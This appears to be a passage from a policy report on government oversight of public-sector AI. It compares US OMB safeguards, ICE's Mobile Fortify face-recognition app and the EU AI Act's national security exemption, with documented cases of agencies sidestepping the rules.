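A president may fail to notify Congress even when the law clearly requires it. In 2014 the Obama administration released five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. The law required 30 days' notice to Congress and barred spending on a transfer without it, but the committees heard about the exchange only as it took place. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, but nobody was prosecuted. The administration argued that waiting would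 have endangered Bergdahl and interfered with the president's constitutional powers. A later president could make the same arguments about an urgent need for an autonomous weapon.

Congress has more power when it can withhold something the Pentagon wants before the deadline passes. In the FY26 NDAA, it held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the defence committees unedited video of its attacks on suspected drug boats. It could likewise withhold money for a particular autonomous weapon until the Pentagon finished tests or delivered an incident report. The Pentagon would then have to satisfy the committees before it could buy the weapon, and nobody would need to sue. But both chambers would have to pass such a condition, and a president who objected could veto the whole defence bill.

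## US federal agencies: rules the executive writes for itself

Civilian agencies also use AI under rules that the executive can rewrite alone. Congress has legislated on only one part of the system, a public list of the AI each agency uses. The safeguards come from memoranda by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and supervises the agencies.

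### From a list to a set of safeguards

In December 2020, President Trump ordered agencies to keep a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Congress made the inventories a legal requirement in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Three years after the order, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found most of them incomplete or inaccurate, according to *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), an article from the government technology news site FedScoop.

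In March 2024, OMB added safeguards for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Its memorandum M-24-10 told agencies to adopt them by December 2024 or stop using the AI. OMB then extended the deadline by up to a year for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Trump returned to office before that year was over, and his budget director, Russell Vought, replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It set a new deadline of 3 April 2026, just over two years after the first memo.

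M-25-21 kept most of the earlier safeguards. An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

1. test the system before using it, in conditions close to real ones;
2. write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights;
3. monitor the system for errors and harm once it is in use;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
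6. offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
7. let users and the public comment, where appropriate.

Someone who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, but that reviewer also works for the agency. An official then signs to accept the risk.

M-24-10 also required agencies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. M-25-21 has no such general requirement. This weakens the right of appeal, because people are unlikely to contest AI output if they do not know the agency used it.

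Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. The earlier M-24-10 also covered AI that significantly influenced a decision. M-25-21 lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including face recognition by law enforcement, risk assessments of immigrants, medical diagnosis and decisions on benefits. An agency can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing why a particular use does not meet the definition.

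The head of each agency appoints a chief AI officer, who can waive any of the safeguards for a particular system, but only after finding that compliance would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver, although OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets it publish only the number of waivers for systems it keeps off the public list. Small, short pilot projects are exempt from the safeguards if the chief AI officer approves them.

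Under M-25-21, an agency "must safely discontinue use" of a high-impact system that has neither the safeguards nor an exemption, but the memo sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using the system. The memo does not cover national security systems, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from the safeguards. A footnote states that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so someone harmed by a non-compliant system cannot sue under it.

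### What happened at the deadline

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies did not have to contribute. Some of the growth since 2024 came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to include research projects, according to its spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

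More than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). When an entry is blank, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the safeguard is missing or the agency just didn't record it.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Their answers and updated inventories varied widely.

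| Agency | Position around the April 2026 deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard entries for 90 high-impact systems in use, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short |
| Energy | Removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot products |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from a records system; its one high-impact system in use did not yet meet every requirement |
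| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but had not finished the independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update |

The memo clearly had some effect. Veterans Affairs completed the paperwork even though it runs more high-impact AI than any other agency, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations.

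Agencies rarely used waivers. The Energy Department had one of the few, for a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact. Agencies removed the high-impact label far more often. Across the government, they listed 110 uses that they presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Removing the label is also easier for an agency than using a waiver, because it ends the duty to apply the safeguards and needs no yearly renewal.

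Some of those decisions were reasonable, since few people's rights depend on an office assistant such as Copilot, but others are harder to accept. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk status. Nine were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. The list also included software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to examine first. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

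Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that this can be "really hard to tell", because most systems inform a person who then decides. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all. But agencies narrowed their labels under President Biden too. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) first classed 33 per cent of its uses as affecting rights or safety, then cut the figure to about 20 per cent, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

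DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. It had been working through a partial government shutdown, but it had known the deadline for a year. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguard entries but deleted some existing ones. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) removed the high-impact label from an identity-checking tool for travellers, gave no reason and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified a licence plate reader as a pilot, a category exempt from the safeguards, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.

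The same update showed that ICE had used a translation tool in immigration interviews for a year before listing it as deployed. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to disappear before their cases ended. The department did not explain whether OMB's rules contributed to that decision.

Even the requirements Congress wrote into law depend on agencies' willingness to comply. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, more than three years after the statute, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agency officials could not explain the delay. GAO could only recommend that the agency write procedures for meeting the requirement, and the agency agreed.

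### How Mobile Fortify works

ICE's face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, was the hardest test of the rules. An officer uses a phone to photograph someone's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to CBP, whose software compares them with government records and returns possible matches with names and other personal details, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. A fact sheet by the advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026) adds that the results can include immigration judges' decisions and whether the person has a deportation order.

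The matching technology comes from the border, where matching is easier. At an airport, CBP can compare a traveller with photographs of the people booked on the flight. On the street, an officer may not know who the person is, so the system has to search a much larger collection, which 404 Media, a technology news site, put at 200 million images.

The more images the software searches, the more false matches it produces. Suppose it matches two different people once in every ten million comparisons. Searching 300 passengers' images would then produce a false match about once in 33,000 searches, while searching 200 million images would produce about 20 every time. Engineers can require a closer resemblance before the software reports a match, but it will then miss more true matches, especially when the photograph is dark or taken at an angle.

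ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025. The public learned of it five weeks later, when 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* reported on leaked emails. One email told officers to use it on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. People cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years, according to an internal document described in 404 Media's *You Can’t Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE’s Facial Recognition App*.

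A WIRED investigation excerpted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* reports an estimate that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times by early 2026. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that officers relied on it during Operation Metro Surge in Minnesota, in which federal agents made about 4,000 arrests.

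### Mobile Fortify under the rules

DHS classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact, so ICE had to apply every safeguard. In DHS's January 2026 inventory, published eight months after the app went into use, ICE marked all of them "in progress": testing, the impact assessment, the independent review, the monitoring plan, the fail-safe and an appeal process. ICE had not yet identified the app's potential impacts, because the assessment meant to identify them was unfinished. It also stated that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying AI models, which belong to CBP.

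M-25-21 requires testing before deployment, but it gave agencies a year to document that they had complied. ICE began using the app 47 days into that year. When the year ended, DHS had published nothing showing that the work was complete. The memo then required ICE to finish the safeguards, obtain a waiver or stop using the app. FedScoop still described the app as in use after the deadline, and the public had no way to find out whether ICE had met the requirements in the meantime.

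The check provided by privacy law also failed. Federal agencies normally publish a privacy impact assessment before they introduce a system that collects personal information. ICE had not done one specifically for Mobile Fortify, according to a letter from rights groups published by EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, although the department's own preliminary analysis had found that an assessment was required.

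DHS also previously had a stricter policy of its own, a 2023 directive that barred officers from taking enforcement action based solely on a face match. According to WIRED reporting quoted in Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says*, the department approved Mobile Fortify after dismantling its central privacy reviews and quietly removing department-wide limits on face recognition.

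The best-documented error comes from a court case in Oregon. An immigration agent testified that he photographed a handcuffed woman twice and that the app returned two different names. He called the first match "a maybe". The agents called out that name to see whether she would react, and when she did not, they scanned her again. One case is not enough to establish the app's error rate, which ICE has not published.

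How officers treat a match matters as much as how often matches are wrong. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had told the committee a match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. An officer could then disregard a birth certificate showing that the person was American. If so, the human oversight the memo requires would not correct the software's mistakes.

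DHS decided that another ICE tool, Palantir's ELITE, was not high-impact because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data", FedScoop reported. ELITE uses generative AI to help officers extract information from records such as warrants. Although an address is not an arrest decision, it can determine which homes officers visit.

Assessing each tool separately may also miss what the tools do together. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* that by October 2026 ICE had 12 AI applications running in a shared data system that connects several of its branches. An incorrect record entered through one application could affect decisions made with another.

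### The department's defence

According to the inventory, the app helps officers in the field, who often have little information about a person and would otherwise have to search several separate databases. DHS has called the app lawful and said it uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited government records.

This defence has some merit. Officers misidentified people long before they had face recognition, and relying on someone's accent or appearance is worse than relying on a good biometric match. With a quick, accurate check, officers could let a citizen go within minutes. But the defence depends on the app's accuracy in street conditions, which the unfinished tests were supposed to measure. WIRED's records indicated that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in those conditions.

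Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes a constitutional objection that would apply even to a perfect app. He argues that although anyone may photograph people in public, extracting a unique identifier from someone's face is like taking a fingerprint and should be subject to the same rules. His colleague Nathan Freed Wessler told 404 Media that Congress had never authorised DHS to use face recognition in this way.

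### Lawsuits and bills

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS, ICE and CBP on 12 January 2026. Their complaint, State of Illinois' *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), challenges the face scans as a "Biometric Scanning Policy", along with the wider deployment of Border Patrol agents in the state. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, they argue that Congress had not authorised the deployment and that it violated both the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law.

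Congress authorised DHS to record foreigners entering and leaving the country, and CBP introduced face matching at the border after years of pilots, public rule-making and privacy reviews. CBP limited how long it kept data and let US citizens opt out. Illinois and Chicago cite this history in their complaint, arguing that DHS abandoned these limits when it took the technology into cities, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*.

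People who had been observing immigration operations brought a separate case in Maine. Court records from the case show how ICE's information about a person can pass into CBP's screening of travellers, according to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026). An encounter with ICE on a street could therefore affect someone at the border much later.

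Democrats in Congress proposed at least two bills. Thompson's January 2026 bill would restrict the app to ports of entry. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which Senator Ed Markey and others introduced in February, would ban ICE and CBP from using face recognition and let individuals sue over violations. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time. The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 could pass such a bill, but Trump could veto it.

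In June 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE intended to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status by scanning their face. Some local police already had access, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). It is unclear how far the training and oversight requirements in M-25-21, which governs federal agencies, would apply to a local officer using a federal app.

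### Why these rules depend on watchdogs

M-25-21 does not let the people it protects sue to enforce it, so someone inside the government has to notice a breach and persuade the agency to act.

Other laws fill part of the gap. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Katyal describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose public health care funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. She sued under the constitutional right to due process, and the court agreed with her because the contractor had not disclosed what the algorithm considered or explained her result. She knew she had lost a specific benefit, but a person whom an officer scans and releases has a much less visible injury and may never learn what the app returned.

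Suing individual officers is also difficult. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper claim damages under the Constitution from a Border Patrol agent who had allegedly used excessive force. Damages from the officer are rarely available, but people can still ask for injunctions and bring some claims against the government itself, so Techdirt's conclusion that suing federal officers is now impossible is too strong.

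The remaining checks are mostly official bodies, and the administration has weakened several of them since January 2025.

**Inspectors general.** In an audit, the DHS inspector general found shortcomings in the department's oversight of AI and warned of a substantial risk to privacy and civil liberties, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Trump dismissed inspectors general in January 2025, including those at Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact AI, and at Health and Human Services, which has the most AI uses overall.

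Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. She declined to reinstate them, partly because he could have dismissed them again after giving proper notice, so the president still got the result he wanted even though the law was clear.

Trump left the DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, in place. In February 2026 Cuffari's office opened an audit of how the department collects, shares and protects biometric data in immigration enforcement. Auditors can establish facts that a plaintiff could not, but the department would still decide whether to follow their recommendations.

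The January 2025 dismissals left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without a quorum. Its staff could still finish some work, and that May they published a report on face scanning at airport checkpoints, but the board could not open new investigations. Its mandate is also limited to counterterrorism, so it might not have been able to examine an immigration app even with all its members.

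The law that created the board gives its members fixed terms but does not expressly protect them from dismissal. Judge Walton inferred that protection from the board's purpose when he ruled the dismissals unlawful. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes this reasoning harder to defend. The commissioners in that case lost even though a statute expressly protected them and the Court had upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Members of a board that only investigates and reports can argue that they exercise less executive power than a regulator, but the wording of their statute gives them weaker support.

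**The DHS civil rights office.** The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated complaints from the public and reviewed some surveillance technology before the department used it. GAO found that the office's scrutiny varied even before the cuts and recommended clearer procedures for assessing bias, according to Biometric Update's *DHS needs to better assess bias, privacy impact of AI surveillance*.

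In March 2025 DHS moved to close its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which had about 150 staff, along with two ombudsman offices that handled complaints about immigration services and detention, saying they had obstructed immigration enforcement. After civil rights groups sued, the department said it would continue the functions the law requires, with far fewer people. Congress had created the office by statute, so DHS could not formally abolish it, but the statute did not set a minimum staff size.

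The department also decided in October 2025 to dissolve the office that oversaw its major purchasing programmes. At least one part of that office was back by May 2026, according to GAO (2026).

### Flexible rules and presidential control

Vought's memo presents lighter rules as a way to improve public services. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to match safeguards to the risk of each use. Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB, has said that slow purchasing and security reviews often leave agencies with outdated technology. Delay can also do harm, for example if paperwork holds up a hospital's use of software that helps doctors notice tumours.

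A memorandum is much quicker to change than a statute. OMB replaced M-24-10 in about a year, while the proposed statutory rules on autonomous weapons would come 14 years after the Pentagon's first directive. The Trump administration kept most of the safeguards it inherited, which suggests that such rules can survive a change of party even without a statute.

The case for presidential control rests on Chief Justice Roberts's argument that officials answer to voters only if the president can remove them. On this view, OMB is the right body to enforce the rules because it works for the president and strongly influences agencies' budgets.

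That influence makes Mobile Fortify hard to explain as an administrative failure. The White House could have told ICE to finish the safeguards or stop using the app. Relying on the president to enforce the rules works when an agency is careless, but it offers little protection when the agency is carrying out one of the president's priorities.

Critics also dispute the claim that the safeguards are too burdensome. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been preparing for similar requirements since March 2024. Veterans Affairs completed the entries for 90 systems by the deadline. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, warns that leaving more of the work to each agency will produce uneven protection, because poorly funded agencies may struggle to build their own safeguards. DHS is not poorly funded, which suggests that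 an agency's willingness matters at least as much as its funding.

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong and clear safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*). Congress could provide these safeguards while keeping the flexibility that OMB values. A statute could let OMB update the technical tests each year, but require agencies to publish the results before deploying a high-impact system and let people sue agencies that do not. Under such a statute, ICE would have had to publish its test results for Mobile Fortify before officers scanned anyone with it.

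## The European Union's AI Act and the exemption for national security

The European Union's AI Act is a general law that limits how police forces, border agencies and welfare offices in all 27 member states use AI. Most other efforts to govern AI have produced ethics guidelines or non-binding recommendations, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, well before chatbots became popular. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agreed on a text on 9 December 2023 and published it in July 2024, according to European Sources Online.

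The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state and people can rely on it in national courts. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as "high-risk". Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt from the entire Act.

### What the Act forbids public bodies to do

Article 5 lists ten banned practices, including two that the EU added in 2026. The bans apply to organisations that use AI as well as those that supply it, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act. Four of the bans matter most for governments.

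The AI Act bans social scoring, which means that nobody may use AI to score people on their behaviour or character over time and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. For example, a city could not cut a family's housing benefit based on an AI score of their social media posts. A tax office can still use AI to find suspicious tax returns, because the data and the consequence belong to the same setting.

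The AI Act bans police from using AI to predict, based solely on a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. They may use it to support an officer's assessment of a person whom verifiable facts already connect to a crime. Software that predicts which streets will have burglaries is generally legal because it does not rate individuals. The word "solely" causes the same difficulty as "principal basis" in the US budget office's memo, since a police force can add one more kind of evidence and argue that the ban no longer applies.

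The Act bans anyone from using AI to build a face recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The American company Clearview AI built its database this way, using online photographs.

The Act bars police from using AI, such as live face recognition, to identify people from a distance as they pass through public places, except for three purposes. The first is to find missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life. The third is to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, including murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

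### How police can get permission for a live scan

Suppose police believe that a murder suspect will pass through a railway station. They would have to meet the following conditions before and after scanning the crowd.

1. The country must have a law that allows live scans for murder cases and sets out how police apply for them. Without such a law, the ban has no exceptions there.
2. The police must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. In an emergency they can register it later.
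3. A judge, or an independent authority whose decisions bind the police, must approve the scan in advance. The scan must be strictly necessary and limited in time, place and the people it targets.
4. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results.
5. The police must notify the national data protection authority and the regulator responsible for enforcing the Act, known as the market surveillance authority.
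6. No official may take a decision that harms someone based on the match alone.

These conditions are much stricter than the rules for ICE's Mobile Fortify app, because someone outside the police has to agree first. But they apply only to live scans. If the police record the crowd and search the footage a week later, the Act treats the search as high-risk instead of banning it. The police would need approval within 48 hours to search for a known suspect, but not to identify an unknown suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the crime. The rules for these later searches have not yet taken effect.

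### High-risk duties for police, migration and benefits

The high-risk list includes software that assesses the reliability of evidence, the chance that someone will reoffend, asylum and visa applications, and eligibility for public benefits. Suppliers must use suitable data, test these systems and document how they work. Agencies that use the systems must monitor their performance, keep their logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee them.

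A public body must also complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before it first uses most high-risk systems. The assessment describes:

- how the body will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it could affect, and what harm it could do to them;
- who will oversee it;
- what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The body sends the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority. This gives an outsider more information than M-25-21 does in the United States, where the required reviewer can work for the agency itself. But the authority does not have to approve the assessment before the system goes into use.

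Public bodies must also register their high-risk systems in an EU database. Anyone can look up a system that decides on benefits, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a separate section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Otherwise, a smuggler could learn which border crossings use a particular tool. But the restriction also prevents journalists, lawyers and the people affected from using the database to find out which systems the police have.

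The Act also allows waivers. A market surveillance authority can temporarily permit the use of a system that has not passed the usual checks, for exceptional reasons such as public security. In urgent cases, the police can start using the system and request permission during or after its use.

### The delay

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a plan to simplify EU digital law, Euronews (2025) reported. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

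| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 bans, except the two added in 2026 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Penalties and national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for biometrics, policing, migration and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the 2027 date for high-risk systems in biometrics, migration and essential services. The impact assessment applies only to high-risk systems, so the delay postpones it too.

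The main practical reason was that the technical standards were late. These standards describe in detail how a supplier can meet the Act's requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The bodies published the first standard in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished.

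The EU could have postponed the suppliers' duties and kept the original date for the impact assessments. Suppliers can reasonably object to a legal duty when nobody has settled how to meet it, but a police force does not need a technical standard to describe whom its software affects or who will answer complaints.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the opposite side. She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and the EU "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing the problem.

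Older systems have even longer to comply. The 2024 Act gave public authorities until August 2030 for high-risk systems already in use, unless their design changes significantly sooner. The EU's large migration and border databases had until the end of 2030. Some police and border systems could therefore run without the Act's safeguards for more than nine years after the Commission proposed them.

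### How governments obtained the national security exemption

The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In December 2022 the national governments agreed on a negotiating position that extended the exemption to defence and national security. France pushed especially hard for this, according to negotiating documents that the journalists' group Investigate Europe reported on in January 2025. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 exempted only military uses and allowed no exceptions to a ban on live face recognition in public. In the final negotiations the governments won both the wider exemption and police exceptions to the ban.

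Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the whole Act, including the Article 5 bans, in so far as they are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organisation, including a private contractor working for an intelligence agency.

The main limit on the exemption is the word "exclusively". If an intelligence agency builds a face recognition system to find foreign spies, the Act does not cover it. If the agency then lends the system to the police to find shoplifters, the Act applies to that use. In practice, the two uses may be hard to tell apart. Denmark's security service, for example, is part of the national police. The government is the first to judge which purpose a system serves, and a regulator with no access to the system is unlikely to discover a mistake.

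### What other European law still requires

Government uses of AI that are exempt from the AI Act can still be subject to other laws. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. The Court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state from activities that could seriously destabilise it, such as terrorism. In 2022 it added that even serious crime is not automatically a threat to national security.

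But *La Quadrature* concerned governments that ordered private companies to keep data. The Court said that when a state collects information itself, without placing duties on companies, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply instead. The AI Act's exemption also names private organisations, which makes it harder to use the Court's reasoning to bring an intelligence contractor back under the Act. The Court has not yet ruled on how far the exemption extends.

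A 2022 ruling on air passenger data deals with AI more directly. EU law lets authorities compare passengers with preset criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals, but the Court held that they cannot use self-learning software that changes those criteria without human review. This limit does not depend on the AI Act.

The European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU member state and has no blanket exemption for national security. A government may interfere with privacy to protect national security, but only under a clear law and as far as necessary in a democratic society. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception of communications needs independent approval at the start, supervision while it continues and a review afterwards. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it found that Moscow police had violated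 the rights of a peaceful protester by using face recognition to identify and arrest him.

These rulings came slowly. The applicants in *Big Brother Watch* brought their first case in 2013, eight years before the final judgment. Governments do not always comply either. In 2016 the court ruled that Hungary's secret surveillance law broke the Convention, partly because a minister rather than a judge approved the surveillance. When the court heard another case in 2022, Hungary still had not fixed the law.

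### The arguments over the exemption

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". A court might have struck down a law that tried to regulate intelligence agencies. Such a law might not even have passed, because the governments that wanted the exemption had enough votes in the Council to block the whole Act. On this view, the Act could bind the police only because it exempted national security.

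There are also practical reasons for the exemption. The AI Act works largely like product safety law, with documentation, inspections and registration. Without the exemption, a regulator in each of 27 countries would need details of secret tools, and a single leak could show an enemy how to avoid detection. Armed forces may also need to change a system within days, as Ukraine's have done with drones. They remain bound by the law of armed conflict, which was written for decisions about killing and is better suited to governing them than the AI Act, which also covers software for sorting job applications.

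Critics can accept much of this and still object to how broad the exemption is. The treaty argument is weaker for private suppliers, because the EU already regulates what companies sell. The need for secrecy justifies a secret register and inspectors with security clearance, but it does not justify leaving an intelligence agency free to use social scoring. A narrower clause could have kept the bans and moved their enforcement to a national court or parliamentary committee that already handles secret material.

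The strongest reason for concern is how governments use the term "national security". In 2021 an international group of news organisations reported that Hungary had used the spyware Pegasus against journalists and lawyers. In January 2022 Hungary's data protection authority announced that the surveillance it had investigated was lawful on national security grounds. The AI Act leaves such judgements to national institutions, so protection is weakest where they defer to the government.

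The exemption is easier to defend for military use abroad than for security services at home. An army is unlikely to use a drone detector against its own country's citizens, and the law of armed conflict applies to the detector's use. A domestic security service that monitors political groups, however, affects people entitled to vote against the government that directs it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

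The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty is open to countries outside Europe. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it that September, but they must also ratify it to be bound by it.

The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. It requires its parties to manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies for violations. But it bans no particular use of AI, imposes no fines and creates no new court for individual complaints. Governments report on their progress to a conference of the parties.

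The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI also leaves out national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Unlike Article 2(3) of the AI Act, however, its text states that these activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. This wording adds no new means of enforcement, but it makes it harder for a government to argue that the exemption removes its other obligations.

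### Who can enforce the Act against a government

Each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Denmark had a law in force on that date and gave the main role to its Agency for Digital Government. Spain had already created a dedicated AI agency. Italy followed in September 2025 and divided the work between its digital agency and its national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister. Finland's supervision law took effect in January 2026. Problems in setting up national authorities were one reason for the 2026 amendments, according to the European Parliament's research service.

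An authority can exist and still do little enforcement. The telecoms regulators of Germany and Slovenia publish guidance on the Act, such as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, but advising companies is very different from investigating a police force. For high-risk AI in policing, migration and justice, the Act requires supervision by the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions, including independence. That independence gives the regulator some protection from the government it inspects.

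The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But Article 99 lets each member state decide whether, and how heavily, its own public bodies can be fined. Under a similar clause in EU data protection law, Germany generally exempts public authorities from fines, while Sweden caps their fines at 10 million kronor, or roughly €900,000. Because a fine on a ministry moves public money from one part of the state to another, an order to stop using a system would usually matter more.

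No public body is known to have been fined or formally investigated under the AI Act, but older laws have produced results. In February 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview AI without a legal basis. Kurier's *Gesichtserkennung bei Klimademo war rechtswidrig* (July 2026) reported that the use of face recognition on climate protesters in Vienna had been unlawful. Officers had stopped and photographed the protesters, and AI later compared the pictures with a database. The AI Act's ban on live scans probably would not have covered this delayed comparison.

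Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach. The Commission can also bring an infringement case against a government, starting with an exchange of formal letters and then going to the Court of Justice. The Court can order a country to pay penalties, but usually only after the country has ignored a first judgment.

### Hungary's law on banned protests

The first serious test of the live-scan ban came within weeks of it taking effect. On 18 March 2025 Hungary's National Assembly passed *Act III of 2025*, which banned assemblies that violate the country's child protection law. Because that law restricted the depiction of homosexuality and gender change to minors, the police could now ban Pride marches. Attending a banned march became an infraction, an offence less serious than a crime, with a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*.

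Hungary already allowed face recognition for infractions that could lead to detention. The new act extended it to every infraction, including jaywalking. Parliament passed the changes within 24 hours and without public consultation, and the face recognition rules took effect on 15 April.

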